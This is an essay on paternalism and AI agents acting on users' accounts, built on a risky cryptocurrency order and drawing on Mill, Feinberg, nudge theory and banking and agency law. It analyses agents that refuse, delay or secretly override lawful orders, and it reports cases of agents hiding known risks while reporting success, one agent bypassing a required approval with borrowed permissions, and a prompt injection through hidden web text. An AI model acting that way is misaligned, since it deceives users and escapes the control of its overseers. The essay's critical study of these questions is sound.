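# Should AI Agents Second-Guess Their Users' Lawful Choices? The Paternalism Objection

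## What counts as second-guessing, and what counts as paternalism

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, for example by paying, sending or deleting. People now connect agents to their brokerage accounts, mailboxes and files, and sometimes ask them to do things that are lawful but risky. Suppose a user tells an agent with access to her brokerage account to sell $40,000 of index funds and put the money into one small cryptocurrency. The money is hers and the trade is legal, but it moves her savings from hundreds of companies into a single asset that could lose most of its value in a week. According to the paternalism objection, an agent that obstructs such an order for her own sake treats a competent adult as though she could not run her own affairs.

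*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI design, raises the general question of when an AI system may constrain, redirect or resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of her longer-term flourishing. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating the ethics of AI agents, scores an agent on how well it preserves the user's control and, separately, on whether it declines harmful actions that its permissions allow. In principle, an agent could lose marks on user control for stopping the cryptocurrency trade, and on declining harmful actions for making it.

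### How an agent acts on an account

Definitions of an agent differ slightly. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system that can perceive and act on an environment in a goal-directed and autonomous way. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the user specifies the goals, and treats autonomy as a matter of degree, based on how much the system does between points of human involvement.

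An agent can reach an account by operating the ordinary screens in a browser where the user has logged in. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents by sending the model a screenshot at each turn and receiving one action back, such as a click or typed text. Alternatively, the company can supply a connector. The American broker Robinhood opened one in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking agents to outside services. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the customer adds the broker's server to her agent software, authenticates, and opens a dedicated account. The agent can then read the balances, positions and order history of all her Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the dedicated one.

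The model then acts through tool calls. It writes a structured request that names an operation and its details (sell, this fund, $40,000), and the surrounding software passes the request to the broker and returns the broker's response as text. Some calls only read information, while others have side effects, which are changes in the world that outlast the conversation. Both halves of the cryptocurrency order, selling the fund and buying the coin, have side effects. If the coin loses half its value overnight, selling it recovers only half the money.

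The example assumes slightly more than the product offered at launch. Robinhood's beta covered only stocks at first, with crypto to follow, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. The Information reported that there were more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July 2026, compared with 27.7 million Robinhood customers, and that people were largely using these accounts to experiment.

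### Eight responses to the order

An agent second-guesses a user when its own assessment of whether her choice is wise affects what it says or does. The responses below are ordered roughly from least to most intrusive, and all but the first can be second-guessing.

| Response | What happens to the $40,000 order |
|---|---|
| Comply silently | The agent makes both trades and reports them. |
| Comply and comment | It makes both trades and adds that her savings now hang on one asset. |
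| Warn | Before trading, it points out that the coin has few buyers and may be hard to sell, then does as she decides. |
| Ask for confirmation | It shows the exact order with its fees and trades only once she approves. |
| Delay | It holds the order until the next day. |
| Refuse | It tells her that it will not place the order. |
| Do something else | It buys $4,000 of the coin, leaves the rest in the funds and tells her so. |
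| Do something else secretly | It makes the same smaller purchase and lets her believe that the whole order went through. |

The last three are overrides, meaning the agent goes against the user's stated wish by declining the instruction or replacing it with another action. The ranking is not strict. In a fast market, a day's delay may cost the user more than a refusal, since after a refusal she can go straight to the broker's app.

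An agent that complies silently may still have noticed the risk. Zhou and colleagues built tasks such as booking a hot-tub session for a client whose record, on another page, says she is pregnant and should avoid hot water. When one DeepSeek model made harmful bookings, it had noted the conflict in its reasoning in 81–87% of cases, and it often then reported success without mentioning it. An agent that does comment on a risk may do so too late. In *ScamWorld* (2026), a test environment that exposes web agents to online fraud, agents that had raised a concern still proceeded in 328 of 1,433 payment episodes. A user who sees the comment only after the payment can no longer use it to decide whether to pay, though it may help with later decisions.

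### Three conditions, and two kinds

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for that person's own good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin breaks the idea into three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or omitting, Z when:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X acts without Y's consent;
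3. X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

The second condition, lack of consent, covers people who don't know what is happening to them as well as people who object. The third, benevolence, is hard to apply to software, whose motives are obscure if it has any. In *Paternalism*, Grill (2012) avoids this difficulty by allowing the benevolence to lie in the justification for an action or policy instead of in anyone's state of mind. One can therefore classify a developer's rule by its rationale. A rule against large cryptocurrency orders is paternalistic if its purpose is to protect customers from losses. If the developer wrote it only to avoid lawsuits, it does not meet the third condition, even though it blocks the same orders.

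The objection has most force for a self-regarding choice, a lawful decision whose foreseeable harms fall mainly on the person who makes it. The word "mainly" is needed because, as Grill points out, almost any part of a person's life has some effect on people who have not agreed to it. The user's children, for example, may inherit less if the coin fails. If every such effect counted, almost no choice would be self-regarding.

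Soft paternalism is interfering only to establish that a choice is informed, voluntary and competent, or when it is not. Hard paternalism is interfering with a choice even though it is all of these. The standard illustration comes from John Stuart Mill: a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and there is no way to tell him of the danger. A soft paternalist may hold him back to find out whether he knows. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let go, while a hard paternalist may keep hold. (Economists sometimes use "soft" to mean merely mild, which is a different distinction.)

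Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, considers a choice eligible for soft intervention when the person lacks the facts, does not adequately understand them, is coerced, or otherwise does not act substantially voluntarily. Strong suspicion that one of these conditions holds is enough for a temporary stop. His example is someone who wants to eat an apple and does not know, as a bystander does, that it is poisoned. In the brokerage case, suppose the coin's code prevents buyers from ever reselling it. The user ordered a speculative coin, but she probably did not mean to order one she could never sell. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Pope cites, doubted that stopping someone in this position is paternalism at all, because it blocks nothing the person has really chosen.

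Grill warns that some conduct looks so self-destructive that an observer assumes it is involuntary, but an observer who keeps assuming this because of the bad consequences alone is imposing his own standard of reasonableness. Likewise, an agent that infers confusion from the size of the bet alone has moved from soft to hard paternalism.

### The responses against the conditions

An agent that complies, with or without a comment, does not interfere with the user's choice. On Dworkin's account, a warning doesn't interfere either. He says that a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with the smoker's liberty or autonomy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler call such measures "libertarian" paternalism, but Dworkin answers that the word "benevolence" would serve their purpose as well.

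The philosopher George Tsai argues that even giving someone reasons can be paternalistic, as well as intrusive and insulting, when the speaker does it because they distrust that person's ability to recognise or weigh those reasons. His objection seems to apply to some warnings but not to most. One sentence telling the user that the coin is thinly traded gives her a fact she may lack. Repeating five paragraphs on diversification after she has answered suggests that the agent did not take her answer seriously.

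A confirmation prompt interferes a little, since the agent waits for the user to respond. Whether it is paternalistic depends on consent and purpose. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises trade approvals that are on by default, and customers can tell their agents to trade without them. If the user chooses to keep approvals on, she has consented to the prompt, much as the client in Grill's example consents to decisions made for her when she hires a professional to manage her finances. A default she never noticed is weaker evidence of consent. If the prompt exists to catch the agent's errors, it does not second-guess her. If she has switched approvals off and the agent still stops to check that she understands the risk, it is practising soft paternalism.

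The same distinction applies to delay, but the stakes are higher because the price moves while she waits. Holding the order only long enough to find out whether she knows about the resale restriction is soft paternalism. Holding it overnight after she has shown that she knows, in the hope that she will cool off, is hard paternalism. If she asked for the overnight wait herself, it is neither. Grill cites Odysseus, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, but leaves open how long a person may bind her future self.

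Refusal is harder to classify, but a refusal for the user's own good is better counted as paternalistic. Dworkin describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend for the first child's benefit. The child had no legal claim to the money, so there seems to be no interference with liberty. Similarly, one could say that the user has no claim on the agent's help and that the broker's own app is still available. But Grill describes a second sense of interference, in which one party substitutes its judgement for another's in an area the other legitimately controls. The user's account is such an area, and she engaged the agent to carry out her decisions about it. The paternalism is more serious the more her access depends on the agent, and if she cannot use the app herself, refusal removes the option.

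An agent that buys $4,000 of the coin instead of $40,000 has clearly put its decision in place of the user's, and if she was informed and competent, this is hard paternalism. If it does this secretly, it also deceives her and denies her the chance to object. Dworkin describes a similar case, in which a husband replaces his sleeping pills with cough medicine to keep his wife from harming herself. He deceives her without asserting anything false. Even if the agent had good reason to doubt that the user understood her choice, soft paternalism would not justify the secrecy, because the agent could have asked her.

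A clarifying question differs from a confirmation prompt, although the two may look alike on screen. Perhaps two coins share the name she typed, or she holds three index funds and did not say which to sell. She has not yet made a definite choice that the agent could interfere with, and the agent asks in order to carry out her wish, whatever the merits of the trade. The first and third conditions therefore both fail. Gabriel and colleagues note that an assistant that seeks too little information makes serious mistakes, while one that seeks too much loses the convenience users wanted. Once the order is clear, asking again which one she meant only delays it.

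### Problems of a different kind

Some reasons for not carrying out an order have nothing to do with paternalism. Gabriel and colleagues propose, as a starting point, that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user to do. If the $40,000 came from fraud, the agent's reason for not spending it would not be the user's own good. Preventing harm to others is also not paternalistic, and Mill accepted it as a reason to interfere. Zhou and colleagues justify checking the hot-tub booking on the grounds that the person at risk is outside the conversation and nobody has accepted the risk, whereas the user who buys the coin has presumably accepted her own.

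An agent may also meet instructions that a third party has planted. If a web page about the coin contains hidden text telling the agent to send the money to a stranger's wallet, ignoring that text is obedience to the user. (A user whom a fraudster has persuaded to give the order herself is a harder case, since the order really is hers.)

Finally, the agent may misread what the user said. In *ScamWorld*, some agents treated a spending limit as approval of unexpected fees. On 105 tasks, agents running on different models reported the same main concern but made opposite decisions. Some cited the user's request as permission, and others cited it as a limit. The agents' stated explanations may not be the real causes of their decisions. Still, an agent that pays a fee the user never approved has not deferred to her, even if it quotes her words to explain why it paid.

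### A joint account and an employer's files

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, but this definition doesn't establish who owns the things the request affects.

Suppose the index funds are in an account the user shares with her husband, and the account's terms let either of them trade alone. (Robinhood avoids this problem by offering agent accounts only to individuals.) The order may be lawful, but half of the foreseeable loss is his. Asking her whether he has agreed protects him, so it is not paternalism towards her. If the agent refuses the order, though, it may be protecting both of them. For such mixed cases, Grill suggests calling reasons paternalistic instead of actions, as with a ban on drunk driving, which protects the driver and everyone else on the road. The agent's refusal can then be tested by asking whether it would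 still refuse after learning that the husband agrees. If it would, its remaining reason is paternalistic. This test does not entitle the agent to contact the husband, because she may not have told him her plans.

At work, the choice may not be self-regarding. An employee who tells an agent to delete a project folder without a backup is risking her employer's property. *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a safety test for financial uses of language models, has a separate category for harming employer interests, which covers breaches of the duty of loyalty such as disclosing confidential information. Most risky office instructions involve no such disloyalty, and the useful question is usually whether the employee has the authority to give them. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Amazon assigned its Kiro agent to repair a software fault. The agent had acquired an engineer's high-level permissions,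 went ahead without the second person's approval that Amazon required for changes to live systems, and knocked out a cloud service in mainland China for about thirteen hours. If the agent had stopped to ask for that approval, it would have been enforcing Amazon's rule without judging what was good for the engineer. When the employee does have authority over the folder, the agent has reason to defer to her because her employer entrusted her with the decision, but only within the limits of that trust. If the agent objects that she will have to spend a weekend rebuilding the folder, the objection concerns her own time, and the question of paternalism returns.

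## The moral case for and against overriding people for their own good

Suppose the user who wants to buy $40,000 of cryptocurrency understands the coin, is thinking clearly, and still wants it after a warning. An agent that stopped her for her own good would be practising hard paternalism. Philosophers have argued for well over a century about whether anyone may do that to a competent adult. Most of them had governments in mind, and some of their arguments apply better to software than others.

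### Mill on knowledge and on choosing

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued from what outsiders can know:

1. An adult has a greater interest in her own well-being than almost anyone else has, and knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances.
2. Outsiders who overrule her must rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or may be true of most people and wrong for her.
3. Outsiders who overrule her in her own affairs will therefore often do so wrongly.

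The presumption that people should never put their savings into one asset is sound for most people, but it may be wrong for someone who has a secure pension and has set this money aside to gamble with. Mill allowed others to press advice on such a person, even if she didn't want it, as long as she had the final say.

The argument looks weaker when the outsider is an expert. The user knows what the money is for, but a broker may know much more about how thinly traded coins behave. Mill could answer that the broker can explain this in a sentence or two, whereas the user would struggle to convey how much she would mind losing the money. If so, it is better to inform her and let her decide. This answer doesn't cover a person who hears the facts and cannot use them. It also makes the case against interference depend on the outsider's ignorance, which may not last. Dworkin therefore holds that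 utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on welfare, supports a presumption against interference but not an absolute ban.

Mill's other argument applies even when the outsider would choose better. In *On Liberty* he compares judgement to a muscle that improves only with use, and he says people use it only when they make choices. Overruling someone therefore deprives her of practice in using her judgement, even if she ends up richer. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez 2025), a philosophical study of AI systems that advise people, cites research in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided as they relied more on AI. This finding supports Mill only indirectly, because nobody had overruled the professionals.

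But one choice can also rule out many later ones. Mill accepted this in the extreme case of a person who sells himself into slavery. He thought the law should not enforce the contract, because the seller gives up the liberty that was the reason for respecting his choice. In *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), Richard Arneson reports Dworkin's broader conclusion that restrictions may be justified if they heighten a person's ability to lead a rationally ordered life. A defender of Mill can reply that a bad investment is nothing like slavery, since the investor can earn, save and choose again. That seems right for most losses, but less so for a retired person who loses everything.

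### Feinberg on sovereignty

Feinberg wanted a case against hard paternalism that would hold even if outsiders knew best. Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, separates four meanings of "autonomy": the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, an ideal of character, and the authority to govern oneself. He models this authority on a state's sovereignty over its territory. The capacity comes in degrees, but the authority is absolute within its boundaries. Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, applied the idea to criminal law. In outline:

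1. A competent adult is sovereign over the part of her life that does not directly involve other people's interests.
2. Sovereignty is all or nothing, so a small intrusion violates it as surely as a large one.
3. The state may therefore never use the criminal law to stop her from making a voluntary choice in that area merely for her own good.

*Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) explains that neither the size of the harm prevented nor the mildness of the coercion makes any difference to whether paternalism is justified.

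Much then depends on what "voluntary" means. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg required a choice to be voluntary enough, by a standard that rises with the size and irreversibility of the possible harm. A $40,000 order would have to meet a higher standard than a $40 one. Coercion, factual mistakes, faulty reasoning and emotional turmoil count against voluntariness, so a payment that a scam victim orders because of a lie may not be voluntary enough.

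One of Arneson's objections to Feinberg's theory is that real sovereigns may base their policies on delusions. The United States may not send troops into Mexico just because Mexican economic policy rests on a demonstrably false theory. If people are like states, their muddled choices deserve protection too, yet Feinberg protects only choices that pass his test. Feinberg replies, as he does about the poisoned apple, that stopping a mistaken person blocks nothing he has really chosen. This reply works well for factual mistakes, but less well for Arneson's example of a man who races his car down a foggy road on impulse and is content to be the kind of person who does such things.

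Arneson also objects to the claim that sovereignty is all or nothing. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates almost every decision both restrict people for their own good, but the theocracy frustrates their interest in running their own lives far more. Arneson thinks it is fanatical to refuse a slight restriction when the good at stake is enormous. A defender of Feinberg might reply that the person who calls the restriction slight is usually the one imposing it. This worry is reasonable, but it concerns the fallibility of the person doing the weighing, which Mill relied on and Feinberg was trying to do without.

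### Paternalism as an insult

Some philosophers find the wrong in what paternalism implies about the other person. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects to one person substituting her judgement for another's on matters that are the other's to decide, and Jonathan Quong stresses the low opinion of the other's judgement that lies behind the interference. *A Third Theory of Paternalism* states the view most starkly: paternalism is objectionable because it is an insult, and no further explanation is needed. The argument can be put as follows:

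1. Whoever overrules a competent adult for her own good implies that she cannot judge well for herself.
2. To imply this, on a matter that is hers to decide, is to insult her.
3. Paternalism therefore wrongs her, even if nobody coerces her and she ends up better off.

This explains why an agent's refusal might annoy the user even if she can place the same order herself in thirty seconds.

But this low opinion of a person's judgment may be accurate. Most people, including clever ones, are poor judges of obscure cryptocurrencies. One can reply that a true belief does not justify every way of acting on it. A man may be right that his friend is bad with money, but that does not entitle him to take her wallet. This reply is less convincing against rules that apply to everyone. A seat-belt law binds the legislators who passed it, so it does not seem to insult any particular driver.

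### Bridges, labels and taxes

In *On Liberty*, Mill accepted some interference but set precise limits on it. He argued that if a bridge is known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn a man about to cross it, seizing him does not really restrict his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk that he will fall, Mill thought that only the man himself could judge whether his reason for crossing was worth it. Others may warn him but not hold him back, unless he is a child, is delirious, or is too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

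Buying a coin that can never be resold is like crossing Mill's unsafe bridge, whereas buying a volatile coin only risks a loss. An agent connected to the user's phone usually has time to warn her, so Mill's permission to seize someone first and explain afterwards will seldom apply to it.

Mill's exception for excitement applies only when the excitement prevents a person from reflecting fully. If excitement alone were enough, an agent could always find a pretext to override its user. A user who has watched a cryptocurrency's price rise all night, for example, is certainly excited. Even under Mill's narrower wording, someone has to decide when a person is too excited to reflect fully, and a formal test of capacity is a better basis for that decision than the observer's alarm.

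Mill also argues that the law may require a warning label on poisons, because no buyer can want to be ignorant of what he has bought. But he objects to requiring a doctor's certificate from every buyer, because that would make poison always expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. Similarly, an agent may tell the user that the coin is thinly traded, but should not insist that a financial adviser approve the trade.

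Mill also argued that a tax meant only to make alcohol harder to get differs from a ban merely in degree and needs the same justification. By this reasoning, an agent that slows down a trade to discourage the user needs the same justification as one that blocks it. But Mill added that since a state has to tax something, it may as well tax goods that people can easily spare. Likewise, an agent that has to ask for approval of some trades anyway can choose to ask about the riskiest ones.

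### Predictable mistakes

Thaler and Sunstein's case for libertarian paternalism relies on a similar point about what is unavoidable. A nudge, in their sense, changes how options are presented without removing any of them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People make predictable mistakes, for example by sticking with whatever option is the default.
2. Someone has to decide how to arrange the options, and no arrangement is neutral.
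3. The arranger should therefore make the better option easier to choose, and leave the others available.

In *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024) give default enrollment in a pension plan as an example of a nudge. They regard the threat to autonomy as the most obvious risk, since a nudge tries to get around a person's reasoning. But they cite research in which making a nudge visible did not weaken it, so a designer has little to gain from hiding it. Besides visibility, they want people to be able to refuse a nudge without penalty.

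They describe a more worrying kind of nudge, the hypernudge, which uses a person's phone data to infer her biases and then learns by trial and error which prompts work on her. She can still choose anything, as she could in a cafeteria that moves the cakes to a high shelf, but the hypernudge is tailored to her alone and keeps adjusting to how she responds.

In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly goes beyond nudges and defends coercion where people fail by their own standards:

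1. People often choose means that defeat their own ends, as when someone who wants a comfortable old age never saves.
2. Information and nudges do not always prevent this.
3. Coercion that corrects the means leaves the person's ends as they were.
4. Coercion is therefore justified when it works and when it costs people less than the mistake would.

Applying this requires knowing the person's ends. The cryptocurrency buyer may want both a secure retirement and a small chance of leaving her job next year, and only she can say how much security she would trade for that chance. Conly's side can reply that governments may limit themselves to ends that almost everyone shares, such as staying healthy. That is a good reply for public policy, but it helps little with a single customer's order.

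Arneson goes further, because he thinks people can also be wrong about their ends. He considers a law that makes hikers wear bright red in the hunting season. Feinberg would look for other justifications, such as protecting hikers who never thought about the danger, or sparing hunters the horror of shooting someone. Arneson finds the law sensible even if every hiker knows the risk and has insurance, and the hunters would feel no guilt. He adds that people differ in their ability to choose well, through no fault of their own, and that ignoring this makes an absolute ban on paternalism look better than it should.

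All these arguments allow an agent to check whether the user understands the $40,000 order. They differ on what the agent may do once she has shown that she understands it.

| Argument | May the agent block an order that the user understands? |
|---|---|
| Mill, from knowledge | No, as long as outsiders know less about her life than she does |
| Mill, from the value of choosing | Only if the trade would end her power to choose |
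| Feinberg, from sovereignty | No, whatever the size of the loss |
| Paternalism as an insult | No, unless something matters more than the insult |
| Thaler and Sunstein | No, because every option must stay available |
| Conly | Yes, if the trade defeats her own ends and blocking it costs her less |
| Arneson | Yes, if this averts a great harm and barely restricts her |

Even the last two rows give an agent little room to intervene here. Blocking the trade would frustrate a considered plan in order to prevent a loss that may never happen, whereas a red jacket costs little and could save a life.

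### What an agent can observe

Feinberg's argument is in one respect weaker when applied to AI agents than to governments, because his absolute rule concerns criminal punishment and an agent cannot send anyone to prison. Arneson points out that Feinberg allowed governments to tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, and left it unclear whether private individuals may act on paternalistic reasons.

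In another respect, the analogy with states suits agents well. Feinberg contrasts a sovereign state with a region whose home rule is a privilege the state can withdraw. A user likewise grants an agent authority over her account and can withdraw it, so an agent that overrules her is like a region overruling the state that empowered it. The comparison is imperfect because the developer also limits what the agent will do, and the user accepted those terms when she signed up.

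Mill's point about general presumptions applies to AI agents too. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted. It searches the patient's record of medication purchases, which can include painkillers bought for a pet, but does not process the evidence that they were for the pet. A brokerage agent could make the same kind of mistake, because it can see the investor's index funds and her order but perhaps not her paid-off house or recent inheritance. But it may be able to read the coin's code in seconds, which she probably cannot, so it is better placed to tell her about the coin than to decide how much of it she should own.

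Soft paternalism also needs a way to tell whether a choice is the user's own. Buijsman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of conditions for autonomy. Competency conditions concern the capacities needed for rational action, such as memory, planning, self-control and emotional regulation. Authenticity conditions require that a person's motives and values be her own, not the product of distortion or illegitimate outside influence.

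An agent can observe some signs that a user may not be competent to make a decision, such as contradicting herself within a few messages or being unable to say in her own words what she is buying. These signs are weak, and a one-line order contains almost none of them. A user who types "sell it all" when it is three in the morning at her home address may be distraught, or she may be travelling in another time zone.

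Authenticity is harder to judge, because it depends on how she came to hold her values. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that, at a minimum, a person must be able to become aware that her values have shifted. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with the help of an AI assistant that was biased for or against it. Their posts and later opinions moved towards the assistant's bias. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view. If people miss this influence on themselves, an agent that sees only the resulting order is unlikely to detect it. The agent may even be the source of the influence, if she has spent months discussing investments with it.

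An agent can also err in the other direction, by treating an unusual preference as inauthentic. Mill complained that English juries made a similar mistake when they decided whether a man was fit to manage his property, taking any departure from the commonplace as evidence of insanity. Buijsman and colleagues propose gentler remedies, including warnings that an AI system may be unreliable in a given case and the right kind of friction before a choice.

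### Whether software can insult

If the insult lies in the interferer's low opinion of the user, software without opinions cannot insult her, but its developer can if he decided how the agent should treat large orders because he thought customers were foolish. If the insult lies in what the act conveys, the developer's opinion matters less than how a reasonable user would interpret the intervention.

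On that view, the form of the intervention matters a good deal. A rule that holds every order above $25,000 for an hour implies nothing about a particular customer, while telling her that, given her past trades, she has probably not thought this through implies a lot about her. But the uniform rule is also more likely to delay people who know exactly what they are doing. An agent that tailors its interventions to each user may therefore stop fewer sound orders but give more offence when it does stop one.

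### One model and millions of users

Suppose that ten million people use the same model, and that each year it blocks a sound decision by one in a thousand of them, or ten thousand people. Fifty thousand human advisers with two hundred clients each and the same error rate would wrong just as many. But the model's mistakes fall on the same kinds of people everywhere, while human advisers make different mistakes, so a client whom one of them turns away can try another.

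This is the modern form of an argument in *On Liberty*. Mill held that people differ at least as much in the lives that suit them as in the shape of their feet, and that society learns which ways of living work by letting people try them. These differences may not matter much for investments, since index funds suit most savers. They matter more for choices such as sending a third of one's salary to relatives abroad, which may look imprudent in one culture and obligatory in another. Buijsman and colleagues cite studies in which ChatGPT tended to align with American norms and values.

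Scale also has an advantage, because a developer can measure a rule's results across many users and correct it for all of them at once, which nobody can do for fifty thousand advisers. Models also don't all agree, as their opposite decisions in *ScamWorld* showed. The argument from scale is therefore strongest against a single dominant model or a rule that every developer has copied.

If the user can easily change products, a refusal restricts her less. Mill thought that buyers' freedom to go elsewhere kept sellers honest, and the same pressure could keep agents from being too cautious. But she has to know that the agent has steered her, and she won't know if it secretly bought $4,000 of the coin instead of $40,000. She also has to reconnect her accounts somewhere else, perhaps while the price is moving, and the rival product may run on the same model. Nallur and colleagues imagine an AI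 wallet that recommends investments, and ask whether a user who once agreed to its nudges, perhaps by leaving a default in place, can withdraw her consent and whether she would know that she could.

Competition may also reward agents that go along with anything, particularly if their owners earn money from each trade. Mill was uneasy about people who profit from the advice they give. He thought adults should be free to gamble, but he would not say whether they should be free to keep a gambling house. A broker that earns a fee on each cryptocurrency trade similarly profits when the user places an order, so its agent's silence about the risk is poor evidence that the trade is a good idea.

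## Instrument, adviser or guardian: the roles an agent could be given

Most arguments about paternalism are about what one person may do to another when they have no particular arrangement, but a user and her agent do have one. A taxi driver who refuses to take a passenger to a casino is meddling, but a friend she has asked to keep her out of casinos is doing what she wanted by refusing. Whether an agent may comment on the $40,000 cryptocurrency order, or stop it, depends partly on the job the user gave the agent.

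An instrument carries out orders. An adviser must tell the user what she needs to know but leaves the decision to her. A guardian may decide for her.

| Role | She says "buy $40,000 of this coin" | She asks "should I buy it?" | Legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | It trades, and asks a question only if the order is unclear. | It looks up facts but recommends nothing. | A bank paying from a current account, or an execution-only broker |
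| Adviser | It tells her that the coin is thinly traded, then does as she decides. | It asks about her savings and plans, then recommends. | A broker who gives advice |
| Guardian | It may refuse, or buy less. | It decides. | A guardian whom a court appoints to manage someone's money |

The same model could fill any of these roles, but the role determines what counts as a failure. If the coin collapses and the agent never mentioned the risk, it has failed as an adviser but not as an instrument.

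### The bank that had to pay

The clearest legal model of an instrument comes from an authorised payment scam, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into ordering the payment. In February 2018 a man claiming to work for Britain's financial regulator telephoned Dr Robin Philipp and, over several calls, convinced him and his wife Fiona that they had to move their savings into "safe accounts". In March, Mrs Philipp went to a Barclays branch twice and ordered transfers of £400,000 and £300,000 to the United Arab Emirates. Barclays made each payment after telephoning her to confirm it. The couple lost most of their life savings. Mrs Philipp sued, arguing that Barclays should not have carried out her orders if it had reasonable grounds to believe she was being defrauded.

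In the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), Lord Leggatt, with the agreement of the other four judges, held that the bank owed her no such duty. His reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. A bank owes its customer the money in her current account and must pay it out on her instructions. This duty is strict, and the wisdom of a payment is not the bank's concern.
2. The bank must also take reasonable care, but only where the contract or the order leaves it some choice about what to do.
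3. A clear order from the customer herself leaves it almost none.
4. A lie that leads her to give the order does not make the order any less hers. She really did intend to send the money, although she would not have done so had she known the truth.
5. The bank therefore had to pay, and refusing would ordinarily have been a breach of contract.

Mrs Philipp had relied on earlier cases in which a director authorised to sign a company's cheques used that power to steal from it. A bank with reasonable grounds to suspect this must make inquiries before it pays. Lord Leggatt explained that permission to pay on someone's behalf does not include permission to defraud them, so in those cases the bank has to check whether the order is really the customer's. An AI agent also gives orders on a customer's behalf. If hidden text on a web page made it send the $40,000 to a stranger, the payment would be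 more like the director's cheque than Mrs Philipp's transfer. A court might still treat the agent's payment differently from the director's, because the software would have no dishonest purpose.

Feinberg would have asked whether Mrs Philipp's decision was voluntary enough to deserve protection. Lord Leggatt had to decide only whether the order was hers, and he left it to regulators and Parliament to decide whether banks should reimburse such victims. His judgment is therefore a good guide to what an instrument's job is, but it does not address whether people should want an instrument. The telephone calls did all that an instrument needs to do, by confirming that she had given the orders and wanted them carried out, but they did not expose the fraud.

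### What an instrument may still question

Even an instrument should ask about an unclear order. In a 1926 case, a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have asked him what he meant before paying. The House of Lords later found that the bank had not been at fault on the facts, but it did not doubt that the duty existed. Similarly, an agent that finds two coins with the name the user typed should ask which one the user meant.

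A bank may also refuse to act unlawfully, and it may have to hold a payment and make inquiries if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the customer lacks the mental capacity to manage her money. But a reasonable suspicion does not always justify refusing a payment. The UK Supreme Court cited a case in which a New Zealand bank refused a payment because it believed, on grounds it called reasonable, that paying would help someone commit a breach of trust. Nothing showed that the belief was true, and the bank had no defence when its customer sued. Under that rule, an instrument that refuses out of caution bears the risk of being wrong.

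An Australian judge suggested a possible further limit, using the example of a carrier who is told to leave goods on a particular loading platform and arrives to find it about to burn. Nobody would expect the carrier to follow the order literally. The judge concluded that a bank should not make a payment if a reasonable banker would know that the customer would object to it if they knew what the bank knew. Lord Leggatt did not decide whether this test is correct, but pointed out that it applies only when the bank knows something the customer does not.

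The coin that can never be resold would probably meet this test, provided the agent has read the code and the user has not. But, as with Mill's bridge, there is usually time to warn her.

### Speaking and then obeying

Human agents often have to do more than a bank does. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, an agent must follow the lawful instructions of the principal, the person the agent acts for. The agent must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the agent's task. Together these duties come close to the adviser's role. If someone acting for a house buyer learns that the roof leaks, he must tell her, and if she still wants to make an offer, he must make it.

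*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes the other main duties. An agent must put the principal's interests before its own, stay within its authority, and act with the care normal for such work, or with the care that fits its special skills if it has any. For software, this would mean that an agent able to read a coin's code in seconds should normally do so and report what it finds.

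An agent's authority also covers reasonable ways of filling gaps in an instruction. Desai and Riedl imagine someone who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier, although the post would cost $75. Since the principal stressed urgency and set no price limit, the assistant probably has authority to do this. Similarly, a user who orders $40,000 of a coin without naming an exchange has let the agent choose the exchange, but not the amount.

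Brokerage law distinguishes between carrying out orders and giving advice. In an execution-only service, the broker places the customer's order and offers no opinion on it. If the broker recommends a trade, it takes on duties to the customer. Under a suitability duty, it needs reasonable grounds for thinking the investment fits the customer's finances, aims and ability to bear losses. Under a best-interest duty, such as the one American brokers owe retail customers under Regulation Best Interest, it must also not put its own interests ahead of the customer's. These duties do not generally apply to a trade that was entirely the customer's idea. Britain and the European Union also have an intermediate arrangement, in which a firm that sells complex investments without advice must usually check whether the customer has enough knowledge and experience to understand the risks, and warn her if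 she doesn't.

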